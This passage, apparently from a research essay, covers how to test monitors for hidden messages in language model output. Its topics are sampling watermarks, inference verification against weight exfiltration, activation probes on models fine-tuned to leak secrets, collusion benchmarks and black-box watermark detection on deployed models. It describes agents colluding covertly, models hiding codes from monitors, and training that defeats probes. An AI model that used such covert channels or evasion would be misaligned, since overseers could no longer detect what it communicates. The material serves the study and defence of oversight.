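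The result changes if the task is to tell whether a text is marked. Suppose half the texts carry a watermark, and someone with the key is right 99% of the time while a sentinel without it is right 52% of the time. They beat guessing by 49 and 2 percentage points, so the normalised gap is (49 − 2)/49, or about 0.96. Anwar and colleagues prove that for a perfect receiver and the best possible sentinel, the normalised gap equals 1 minus the total variation distance between marked and clean text, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A large gap on this task therefore shows how well the watermark is hidden, but it doesn't show that the method would find a code whose purpose the tester didn't know.

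### A payload that the task needs

A fair test of the gap requires hidden content that changes the answer, which a multi-bit watermark can supply. For example, the tester could ask a question with two equally likely answers, make sure that the visible text doesn't reveal which is right, and encode the right one as a single bit. Only the receiver gets the decoding software. In the earlier ten-bit example, the decoder recovered each bit correctly 91% of the time. If one of those bits encodes the answer, the receiver's accuracy rises from 50% to 91% while the sentinel's stays at 50%. The gap is then 41 points and the normalised gap is 1.

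If a paraphraser leaves only a quarter of the watermark's positions intact, the receiver reads the bit correctly 63% of the time, so the gap shrinks to 13 points. But the normalised gap is still 1, because the sentinel still does no better than chance. A tester who reported only the normalised gap would wrongly conclude that the paraphraser had no effect.

The sham for this trial is the same watermark carrying random bits unrelated to the answers. Any gap that remains with the sham must come from something other than the payload, such as a difference in the two agents' abilities. Because the receiver has decoding software, the trial doesn't test whether a model could learn to read such a code by itself. To test that, the tester would need a code that the model has been trained to use, such as "Sun" and "Moon" or Roger and Greenblatt's stock sentences for election years.

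The tester must also choose the right task. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message leaves no gap on any of them. They also describe a message that is useless until the receiver learns another fact. Suppose the right answer is a bit Y, and W is a random bit that the receiver will see only in deployment. The sender hides a 1 if Y and W differ and a 0 if they are the same. The message alone gives no information about Y, but combined with W it gives Y exactly. Planting such a message would show whether an audit gives the receiver everything it would have in deployment.

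### Recomputing the sampling

Another kind of monitor checks whether the software drew each token correctly, regardless of what the text means. The randomness in sampling comes from a seed, a number from which the software computes values that look random. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, focus on a common method called Gumbel-max sampling. The software uses the seed to compute a noise value g for each token, then chooses the token with the highest

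logit + T × g

where T is the temperature. A verifier with the same model and seed can repeat the calculation. Suppose "big" has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, while "large" has 1.6 and 0.9. At T = 1 the totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so the software should output "large". If the text contains "big", the verifier records a discrepancy of 0.4. Rounding differences between computers can reverse near ties, but Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier can check a whole text in one pass, which is faster than generating it again.

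Rinberg and colleagues, in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this method against an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the model's weights in its responses. A trusted log keeps every prompt, response and seed, and an isolated server checks a random sample. To limit what could leak, they count the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position. A position with only one acceptable token can't carry any hidden information, and a position with two can carry at most one bit. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the possible leak to under 0.5%, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take over 200 days.

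The limit is less reassuring for short messages, such as the single bit needed in the election-year demonstration. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of positions in a response allow more than one acceptable token. If each of those positions allows two tokens, a 500-token response could carry about ten bits.

Such a verifier would probably catch a watermark added during sampling very easily. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes one that also uses Gumbel-max sampling, but derives the noise from a secret key and the preceding four tokens. A verifier that computes the noise from the logged seed would get unrelated values, so where two words are equally likely, the text would match the word it computes only half the time. This mismatch is much like the one caused by a wrong seed, which Karvonen and colleagues detected reliably within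 a few thousand tokens in tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

Red-green watermarks would cause mismatches too. With δ = 2, the green word in an evenly matched pair goes from 50% to 88%, so the watermark changes the choice 38% of the time. Even the undetectable watermark of Christ and colleagues should fail this check. Their proof concerns programs that see only prompts and responses, whereas the verifier also has the seed that honest software would have used. (If the watermark were part of the approved software, the verifier would have its key and find nothing wrong.)

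But this verifier would miss a code in the model's weights. When the two-word copy writes "Sun" for heads, its weights give "Sun" a high logit. The verifier runs the same weights, gets the same logit and accepts the token. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme offers no defence when a leak is the model's intended behaviour. On such codes, the verifier's hit rate would be no higher than its false-alarm rate, even if it had caught every watermark planted in the sampler.

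A tester could demonstrate this by planting the same watermark in two places. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues, who found that a student model can learn to reproduce its teacher's watermark without any special sampling. The tester would put the watermark in the teacher's sampling software, then train a student on the output. A keyed detector should find the watermark in text from both models, but the verifier should flag only the teacher if it checks each model against its own weights. If it checked the student against the weights from before training, it would probably flag the student too, but it would also flag a model retrained on unmarked text.

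## Experiments on tools that read a model's internal activations

The teacher and the student in that test can produce text with the same watermark, but only the student's network computes it. A tool that reads activations can only find what the network represents, so the teacher and the student test the tool in very different ways.

### Where the watermark enters

Suppose the network gives "big" and "large" equal probability, and the key favours "large". Until the software draws the word, the activations are the same as with any other key or no key, so nothing in them indicates that "large" will be chosen. After the draw, the network takes "large" as input and its later activations reflect the word, but they would be identical if ordinary sampling had picked it.

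A probe can't extract anything about a sampler watermark's key that an ideal text monitor couldn't. It might still do better than a real text monitor, because the activations contain the network's predictions, and a probe could detect that a text keeps departing from them. A high hit rate on sampler watermarks would show that the probe is sensitive to odd wording, but not that it can detect when a network is computing what to hide.

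A tester with the key can check whether a planted watermark is in the network itself or is added by the sampling software. At each position, the tester adds up the probabilities that the network gives to the green tokens, before the sampling software changes them. If half the vocabulary is green, the total should average about 0.5 for the teacher, because the key does not affect its network. The average should be higher for a student that has learned the watermark, because under ordinary sampling the extra green tokens can only come from the network's probabilities.

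A model can also learn to change its watermark on instruction. An independent researcher trained Llama 3.1 8B to favour one half of the vocabulary (the red tokens) when the system prompt contained "mode: red" and the other half (the blue tokens) when it contained "mode: blue". Counting tokens identified the mode in 82% of responses. The model then rewrote the answer options for 200 multiple-choice questions, with the correct option in red mode and the others in blue. A program that picked the option with the most red tokens was right 44% of the time, compared with 12% on the original wording. The researcher had given the model the correct answers, and a program did the decoding, so the experiment did not show a model passing hidden information to itself. But the network had to compute the choice of words, so the planted watermark is a fair test for a probe.

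The researcher first split the vocabulary into odd and even token numbers, then switched to a split that is easier to learn. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the new split uses a plane through this space to divide the tokens into two halves. If h is the network's final state and e is a token's output embedding, the token's logit is e · h. Let v be a vector perpendicular to the plane. Adding c × v to the final state changes each token's logit by c × (e · v), which raises the logits of tokens on one side of the plane relative to those on the other. A single direction in the activations can therefore carry the whole watermark, which is not possible when the vocabulary is split by odd and even token numbers.

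A linear probe looks for a direction in a model's activations, so planted watermarks based on a plane are probably among the easiest for it to find. A code hidden in the meaning of a text might be much harder to find.

### Secrets trained into the weights

In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, researchers fine-tuned Llama and Ministral models to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt. The secret becomes 32 bits, and each of the response's 32 tokens comes from the half of the vocabulary that matches the next bit. When the researchers split the vocabulary into odd and even token numbers, one version of Llama 3.1 8B conveyed 17% of secrets without error, and one version of Ministral 8B conveyed 24%. When they split it with a plane instead, an idea they adapted from watermarking, the figures rose to 30% and 43%.

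Because the secret is in the prompt, even an unaltered model's activations contain some trace of it. The researchers therefore compared probes on the altered models with probes on the originals. One kind of probe predicted the individual bits, which requires knowing the code. In most of the altered models, it was 95% to 100% accurate at the final layer, compared with about 60% in the originals. High accuracy is expected at this layer because its state determines the probabilities of the next token. If a model reliably picks a token from the correct half, that state must contain the bit.

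The other kind of probe reconstructs a numerical representation of the secret from the activations, without needing the code. Its score is the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and true representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In one version of Llama, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.51. That model's training included ordinary instructions as well as secrets, so the trace doesn't seem to require a model that only leaks secrets.

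However, the tester must know the secrets to train this probe. A tester who planted the secrets already knows them, but when a code has emerged in a chain of thought, it may be that nobody knows what content to look for.

The researchers also tested whether the probes work when the usual decoder cannot recover the secret. To block the decoder, they scrambled the 32 bits with a second sequence calculated from the secret. The reconstruction probe still scored higher than on the original models, except on the versions of Ministral in which training had updated all the weights. The bit probe succeeded in only three of eight cases. The researchers conclude that internal traces alone can reveal this kind of training. But the scrambled bits are still a fixed function of the secret, so someone with the random seeds behind the planes could calculate the bits for all 456,976 possible secrets and look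 for a match. The responses may therefore still have contained the secret.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and to four-character secrets that could include digits and symbols. The altered models conveyed about 97% of bits correctly, but a single wrong bit spoils a secret, so on average only 48.6% of secrets arrived intact. That rate could have risen further, because Westphal and colleagues deliberately stopped training when it reached about 50%.

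The experiments used two reconstruction probes, one linear and one a small neural network. A probe flagged a model only if the probe's score was outside the range expected for the original model at every tracked layer. Each of the five altered models was flagged by at least one probe, but the linear probe missed Qwen3 14B and the neural network missed Llama 3.1 8B.

Five hits out of five are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 55%, and an alarm from either probe counts as a hit, so false alarms from both count too. The bigger problem is that Westphal and colleagues set their threshold, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, by repeating the procedure on the original models, while the models a defender most needs to clear are those that someone has fine-tuned for an innocent purpose. For example, a model trained to quote reference numbers from customers' letters may well keep such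 details available in its later layers, and the probe might flag it.

A better sham control would be a model trained on the same prompts and the same kind of constrained text, but with each response encoding the secret from a different prompt. Its wording would be just as odd, but training would not reward it for retaining the secret in its own prompt. If the probe flagged this model too, the probe would be responding to the fine-tuning rather than the leak.

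Further training against linear probes alone defeated both kinds of probe on all five models, but detection returned when Westphal and colleagues tested the models on prompts that all followed a single sentence template. A probe's hit rate on ordinary planted signals therefore does not predict how it would perform on a model whose training had penalised detectable traces. The hit rate may also depend heavily on the prompts in the trial.

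### Agents with instructions to collude

Instructing a model to hide something takes much less work than retraining it to do so. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions in NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting agents that secretly work together.

The core of NARCBench is 50 scenarios in which four agents discuss a decision and then vote, for example on which of two patients should receive a liver. Each scenario has a control version and a collusion version, in which two of the agents have instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. Rose and colleagues discarded the runs in which the two didn't collude, which left 36. They then trained a linear probe to separate the activations of colluders from those of honest agents.

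The probe gives each agent a score, and most of the benchmark's five methods combine the four scores into one for the whole group. The simplest takes the highest score. Another, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 would give 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the probe.

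The steganographic task is a game of blackjack. One player keeps a running count of the cards, which shows whether the remaining cards favour the players, and uses ordinary table talk to signal the count to a partner, who bets accordingly. Each pair invents its own code before the game. In one game, a question meant a low count, a plain statement meant a medium count and an enthusiastic remark meant a high count. The experiment included 20 games with such a pair and 20 without. The codes use the tone and content of remarks, so they have little in common with a token watermark.

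Monitors that read the table talk had trouble identifying the collusive games. Qwen3-32B flagged one of the 20 collusive games, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games, including the clean ones. When Rose and colleagues gave Claude examples of card counting, it classified every game correctly. With examples from the committee scenarios, the only ones the probes were trained on, it flagged 11 of the 20 collusive games and none of the clean ones.

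The probes, trained only on the committees, did much better. Rose and colleagues tested five methods on four models, and the best method for each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games. But a real user would have to choose a method without seeing these results. On GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 and Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The choice mattered less on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, where all five methods scored at least 0.99.

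The probes probably did not detect the code itself. In nine of the 20 collusive games, the correlation between the partner's bets and the count was below 0.5. In three of those it was negative, so the partner tended to bet less when the cards were good. Rose and colleagues kept these games because the players were still attempting the scheme. Yet all the methods separated collusion from clean play almost perfectly on the same games, so their success evidently didn't depend on whether the message got through.

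A simpler explanation is that the probes detected the colluders' secret instructions. Each colluder's system prompt described its secret role on a card-counting team, and this prompt was still in the model's context when Rose and colleagues recorded the activations. The probes had learned from committees in which every colluder had a secret instruction and no honest agent did. Rose and colleagues checked for artefacts by training a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed. But neither half had a secret instruction, so the check couldn't reveal this problem.

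### From instructed to emergent collusion

Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on collusion that nobody had requested. They used a set-up devised by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents must accept or reject each other's work, but a bug keeps their messages too short for either to check the other's work properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent accepted the work anyway.

On these rounds, three of the five methods were no better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. The labels are also uncertain because, as Rose and colleagues point out, the agents may have colluded deliberately or just shown poor judgement.

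Rose and colleagues' second test imitated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message channel. It provides very little evidence for or against the probes. Only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution for others to use, so the AUROC, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, has a standard error of roughly 0.15. The probes also came from a different model with larger activations, which they had to cut down to fit.

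### The instruction or the decision

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested the simpler explanation directly by adding agents that were told to collude but refused. They reused NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. The refusers received the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, word for word, plus a note that they had decided not to take part.

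Mohsin and Rahman compared three linear probes. The first followed the NARCBench recipe, with colluders as positive examples and honest agents as negative examples. The second added negative examples that superficially resembled colluders, such as agents that refused to collude and honest agents with a private channel. The third was trained on agents that all had the same prompt and could choose whether to join the scheme. The table gives the AUROC for individual agents.

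| Comparison | NARCBench recipe | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same agents, instruction removed | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Joiners and refusers, same prompt | – | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Models with and without a trained-in goal | – | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The NARCBench recipe could not separate colluders from refusers at all. Mohsin and Rahman's version of AcMAS, another published detector, had the same weakness. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, compared with 19% of agents given no special instruction.

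Training with refusers raised the AUROC to 1.00, but the probe could have learned to detect a note that appeared in the refusers' prompts and not in the colluders'. Mohsin and Rahman therefore ran the same messages through the network again without the instruction, the note or the private conversation, and the AUROC fell to 0.61. In a second task, where agents reviewed code, and on two other models, it fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80. Most of the signal came from the instruction, though not all of it.

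Some of this drop might have occurred because colluders' messages without an instruction were new to the probe. A different comparison avoids this problem by using runs in which agents had the colluders' prompt but never acted on it, meaning they made no private deal and didn't vote for the worse option. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the clean runs, the probe flagged 59% of these runs and 90% of the runs in which the colluders did act.

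The probe trained on free choices can't rely on the instruction, because the instruction was the same whether the model joined the collusion or refused. The probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.98 in new scenarios, so the activations contain information about the decision. It is still a weak detector, since the best version caught 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and adding more training examples didn't help.

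Mohsin and Rahman found other ways for a detector to look better than it is. A rule that flags any vote for the worse option achieves an AUROC of 0.99 if the detector can see the votes, but it detects nothing before the vote. A detector's score could be misleading for the same reason in a trial where a planted message changes a model's answer. The tester should record the activations before the answer appears and include attempts that fail.

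Even without the votes, four simple features, such as the length of an agent's messages and its place in the speaking order, separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.54. A probe that only has to distinguish text with planted watermarks from untouched text may therefore have learned equally trivial features.

Mohsin and Rahman also object to the small number of clean runs in NARCBench. Outside the committee scenarios, each part of the benchmark has at most 36. That is too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate, because even 36 runs without an alarm would be compatible with a true rate of 8%. Mohsin and Rahman's main comparison used 1,900 clean runs.

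### A goal without an instruction

Probes may still be able to detect more than instructions. Mohsin and Rahman trained one version of Qwen3-14B on the replies of agents that had colluded, after removing the instruction from their prompts. They trained another in the same way on the replies of agents that had coordinated honestly. Both versions then took part in new committees with the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the version trained on colluding agents' replies voted for the worse option 96% of the time, and the other never did.

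The probe trained with refusers separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, although all the colluders in its training data had been following instructions. It scored 0.991 on messages written before any colluding agent had publicly argued for the worse option. A classifier that counted words in the public messages reached 0.81, even though it was trained on these same discussions.

The ranking carried over to the new models, but the threshold did not. At the threshold that had given 1% false alarms, the probe flagged every committee with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of those with the honestly trained version and 28% of those with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the committees with the goal.

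It is also unclear what the probe detected. The honest version controls for the general effects of fine-tuning, but the two sets of replies may have differed in style, and the probe could be detecting how colluders write. Mohsin and Rahman favour the interpretation that it detects an active goal the agent hasn't refused, whatever the goal's source. One experiment gives this some support. When they erased the probe's direction from the activations of instructed colluders, the share of successful schemes fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction caused no such drop, so the probe's direction evidently plays some part in the behaviour.

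On emergent collusion, however, the same probe did no better than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.50 on the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, where a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. (Rose and colleagues, who generated their own runs of that set-up, found that the agents stated their reasons in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds. Whether text monitors would do well here seems to depend on the model.)

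A probe can score 0.995 on a goal that a tester trained into the weights and 0.50 on collusion that arose by itself. The two tests used different tasks and models, so the gap can't be attributed to planting alone. Sampler watermarks never enter the network's computation. Training a planted signal into the weights solves that problem, but it doesn't make the signal resemble behavior that arises by itself.

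### Models that have the code and don't use it

A trial of activation tools should include models that received the instruction or training for the planted watermark but don't use it. If the watermark is planted by instruction, the tester can give every model the same codebook and leave each free to use it or not, then use the key to identify which responses contain the code. This is better than telling some models not to use the codebook, because the probe could detect that extra instruction.

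If the watermark is trained into a model's weights, the tester also needs models that went through the same training but did not learn to produce the watermark. Failed training runs may supply some of these. In Roger and Greenblatt's experiment with election years, two of six training runs failed to produce a model that used the code accurately. A probe that flagged those two models as readily as the other four would be detecting the training rather than the use of the code.

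A model with a switchable watermark is another option, since the same weights can supply both the watermarked and unwatermarked arms. The tester still has to check with the key that the watermark is absent when switched off. When the red and blue model had no mode in its system prompt, its responses drifted towards blue, so a tester who labelled them clean would have counted some correct detections as false alarms.

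The tester should also set the alarm threshold on these non-users. If the probe then catches few of the models that use the code, its high score at distinguishing them from untouched models came mostly from detecting the instruction or the fine-tuning.

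## Watermarks in deployed models as a field test

Researchers made the planted signals described so far for their own experiments. In 2026, AI companies began to watermark ordinary output on a large scale, producing far more text with a known hidden signal than any laboratory could. This also let an outside researcher test an unkeyed detector on a watermark whose settings only the provider knew.

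### Why companies began marking text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to ensure that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible and exempts minor editing help. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

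The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary code that six independent experts drafted to help companies comply. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The code accepts watermarking as one way to mark content and commits signatories to providing a means of detection. About 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

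### Which text carries a watermark

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which chooses tokens by a keyed tournament. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark applies worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it to one region. By early December, the table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 models. Six of the older models may not reliably produce the watermark if the user changes sampling settings such as temperature.

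Anthropic acknowledges that the signal is weak in short or factual text, in code, and in human text that Claude has only proofread.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) measured these limits in *Watermarks Without Verification*, using the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a simple keyed detector caught 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On code it did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57. Between 25% and 31% of the watermarked programs were identical, character for character, to those the same random seed produced without the watermark.

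Google has watermarked text in its consumer Gemini products since 2024. OpenAI announced a phased introduction in October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), OpenAI considers its watermark, textGrain, at least as good as SynthID for text. The rollout begins with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, while API customers worldwide can opt in.

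Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a 1% false-alarm target. If the 80% and 17% detection rates refer to passages of the same length and the scores are roughly normally distributed, changing a quarter of the words removed more than half of the signal. The dilution formula predicts about that much loss for a hash that uses two earlier tokens.

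It is less clear what other signatories do with text. For Meta, InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) mentions only image marking.

Tests on hidden reasoning would need watermarks in the chain of thought as well as in the answers. Anthropic says its watermark covers all text generated by supported models, but neither of its two documents mentions reasoning. It is also unclear whether Google or OpenAI watermark their models' reasoning. For now, production watermarks are safer to use as test signals in final answers and in the messages agents send one another.

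Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and several other groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. But the detector wouldn't show how strong the watermark is or how predictable text must be before the software stops marking it. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can check these settings.

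### Looking for a watermark without the key

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test it for a watermark. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, devised three such tests for different families of watermark. The one for red-green watermarks, which also detects SynthID-Text, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to copy the start of a sentence, such as "I bought 3333", and complete it with a random word from a list of four fruits.
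2. Repeat this with ten openings and nine digits, collecting 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations.
3. Find the share p of answers that name a particular fruit, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Flag each combination where this value is unusually high or low for its opening, by more than 1.96 standard deviations.
5. For each digit, count how many openings have flags in the same direction. The test statistic S is roughly the highest count minus the lowest.
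6. Shuffle the 90 values 10,000 times and recalculate S. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as high as in the real data.

If the repeated digits fill the watermark's hash window, the key favours the same fruits after "3333" whatever the opening. If plums are unusually rare after "3333" for nine of the ten openings, and "7777" has no flags, then S = 9. An unmarked model may tend to choose plums, but that tendency shouldn't change with the digit in the same way for every opening.

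The second test checks for low variety in responses. Some watermarks start each response at a random place in a fixed list of keys, so a list of 256 keys allows at most 256 different responses to the same prompt. The third test checks for watermarks that switch off when a context repeats. It compares how often the model chooses each of two fruits when the context is new and when it has appeared before.

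In trials on seven open models, each test typically detected only the watermark family it was designed for. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated that the red-green test costs under $3 and the other two cost less. None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. But no provider had stated that these models were watermarked, so the tests could have missed a watermark or there could have been none to find.

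### Ten null results on a marked model

Anthropic's announcement made it possible to try the red-green test on a deployed model that was supposed to have a watermark. In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran it on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations. Some varied the number of digits, split the digits into groups of different lengths, or replaced them with nonsense words. Others used different fruits, sent requests one at a time instead of in batches, or had Claude write a paragraph first.

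None of the ten configurations detected a watermark. One was uninformative because Claude chose "pears" in 612 of 628 answers. In the other nine, S never exceeded 2, whereas a local copy of Qwen2.5-3B with the standard SynthID-Text watermark scored 9 or 10.

On the local model, the test found the watermark in 30 of 30 trials with only three answers for each combination. Anyone who had calibrated it there would have expected it to work on Claude, but it failed on another version of the same scheme. This casts doubt on whether a hit rate on planted watermarks can predict the hit rate on codes that nobody planted.

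The failure might come from the blind spot that Desyatirikov reproduced on the local model by extending repeated-context masking to the prompt. This one change reduced S from 9 to 1, the same as with no watermark. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's software handles prompts this way.

### Repairs that created new errors

The test avoids the blind spot only if the digits appear for the first time in the model's answer. Desyatirikov therefore described the number in words, for example as twelve copies of the digit 3. This version detected the watermark in the altered local model, but it also gave S = 6 (p = 0.0007) on the unmarked one, because naming a digit had changed which fruit the model tended to choose.

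In the next version, the model had to write two lines in one response, each with a number and a fruit. Masking turns the watermark off at the second fruit if the second line repeats the first line's number, and leaves it on if the number is new. Only a watermarked model's choice of the second fruit should therefore depend on whether the number is repeated.

The two-line test gave the right result on all three local versions: the standard watermark, the altered one and no watermark. Among the Claude models, it flagged Fable 5.1 but also Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic was not yet watermarking.

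The false alarm came from how Claude planned its answer. The first fruit it chose depended on the request. Fable opened with bananas in 42% of responses when the numbers were the same and 13% when they differed. Because neither Claude model ever chose the same fruit twice, the first choice affected the second. Tests on the unmarked Qwen model had not revealed this problem, which appeared only in tests on an unmarked Claude model.

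### A detection that broke its own rules

In the final version, the prompt contained a forty-digit number with a space after each digit. Claude had to write the number without spaces and then choose a fruit. The nine numbers differed only in their last digit, so that Claude would have little reason to treat them differently.

Desyatirikov set the rules for a detection before collecting the data. The p-value had to be below 0.01 on Fable and above 0.05 on Haiku 4.5, the choices had to vary enough, and the refusals couldn't be concentrated on particular numbers.

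Fable reached S = 4 with a p-value of 0.0005, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, two models that Anthropic was not yet marking, scored S = 1. Fable chose kiwis about 70% of the time after numbers ending in 1 or 2, but only about 20% of the time after numbers ending in 3, 5 or 6.

However, Fable's safety filter refused 44% of these requests, classifying them as a cybersecurity matter. In the first round, it refused some final digits more than twice as often as others. A filter that removes certain answers could create such a pattern alone, so the result was inconclusive under the planned analysis. The pattern also appeared in combinations with few refusals, but Desyatirikov ran that check only after seeing the data. The p-value rose to 0.055 when Desyatirikov estimated the noise with the formula in Gloaguen and colleagues' paper instead of the one in their code.

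A later experiment showed that an unmarked model could produce an equally large shift. Desyatirikov took the share of answers that named the model's favourite fruit, adjusted it for the opening, and averaged it for each final digit. The shift was the difference between the highest and lowest averages, which was 0.57 on Fable, 0.12 on Sonnet 5, 0.07 on Haiku 4.5 and 0.59 on an unmarked Qwen3-8B.

With 50 simulated answers per combination, the planned test also raised a false alarm on this unmarked model in all five runs. S ranged from 3 to 6 in those runs, and Fable's S was 4. The watermarked versions scored between 7 and 9. So neither the p-value nor the size of the shift on Fable is enough to show that a watermark caused the shift.

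### The same models before and after marking

By 8 November, Anthropic also listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as watermarked. Desyatirikov sent the same prompts as before to both models and to two newer ones that Anthropic had watermarked from launch. The last column of the table shows how closely each model's preferences across the nine final digits matched Fable's.

| Model | Month | Listed as marked | S | p-value | Shift | Correlation with Fable |
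|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.57 | – |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 4 | 0.016 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

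Sonnet 5 provides the best evidence that the test responds to Claude's watermark. Its shift rose from 0.12 to 0.47 after Anthropic listed it as marked, and its new preferences closely resembled Fable's, as expected if the two models share keys. It refused none of the requests, so a filter can't explain the change. A built-in bias toward certain digits is also an unlikely explanation, because the model's name and the prompts stayed the same. But Anthropic doesn't state whether it changed anything else about how it runs the model. Even this result was inconclusive under the planned rules, because the p-value of 0.016 fell between the two thresholds.

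Haiku 4.5 is harder to explain. Its discrete test stayed null, and its shift barely changed. Anthropic's warning about changed sampling settings covers this model, but Desyatirikov used the default settings. Haiku 4.5 also copied the number correctly in only 46% of responses, which may have weakened the pattern. But if only the correct responses had shifted, and by as much as Sonnet 5's, the overall shift would still have been about 0.22, well above the measured 0.13.

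The two newer models add less evidence because nobody tested them before marking. They may resemble Fable because they share its watermark keys, or because similar training gave them similar preferences. (Haiku 5.5 scored S = 0 despite a clear shift, probably because it chose kiwis 76% of the time, which left few unusual values to flag.)

Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift. Anthropic's detector could establish whether the responses contain a watermark, but Desyatirikov didn't have access to it.

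### A checklist for auditors

Desyatirikov's eight recommendations would also be useful in a search for codes that nobody planted:

- Validate the whole test on a known signal, in the same position and with the same sample size as in the real test.
- Use controls from the same model family.
- Check that the model's choice is uncertain within each combination, since an even overall split can hide choices that are nearly fixed.
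- Find out how the model divides text into tokens. Claude appears to group digits in threes, while Qwen reads them one at a time.
- State what a null result assumes about the deployed system, such as stable keys.
- Check whether refusals or faulty answers depend on the context being tested.
- When comparing two kinds of request, make sure that the wording doesn't change the model's behaviour before the point of interest.
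- Look at the pattern across all contexts, because one conspicuous string can produce a large effect.

Comparing the same model with and without the watermark would be an even better control, as the comparison on Sonnet 5 suggests. An outsider can do this only if the provider switches the watermark on at a known time or releases both watermarked and unwatermarked output.

### Production text as a test set

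A provider with the key now has a huge stock of labelled test signals. It can sort texts by their keyed scores to get signals of different strengths, and generate controls by running the same model with the watermark off. Google has already served both marked and unmarked answers to users, in a trial with nearly 20 million Gemini responses that compared their ratings of the two.

This stock would be most useful for testing tools that compare many responses or rewrite text. A monitor that reads one response at a time should find very little. When Nemecek and colleagues had a language model compare marked and unmarked answers to 500 questions, it favoured the marked version 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama. (They asked which answer was better, not which had a watermark, so this is only indirect evidence.)

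A provider could also check a paraphrasing defence continuously by scoring ordinary responses for the watermark before and after the rewrite. This works only if the paraphraser doesn't use the same watermark key. If a watermarked Claude model rewrites the text, it adds a new watermark through its own choice of words, as Anthropic says happens when Claude translates. The result could score as high as the original even if none of the original watermark survived.

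Outside researchers need the provider's help to use this material. Nemecek and colleagues call for matched outputs with and without the watermark, disclosure of the settings, and a detector that returns a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, propose certificates before release, signed detector reports and regular recalibration. Published error rates would especially help anyone using the detector's results as labels.

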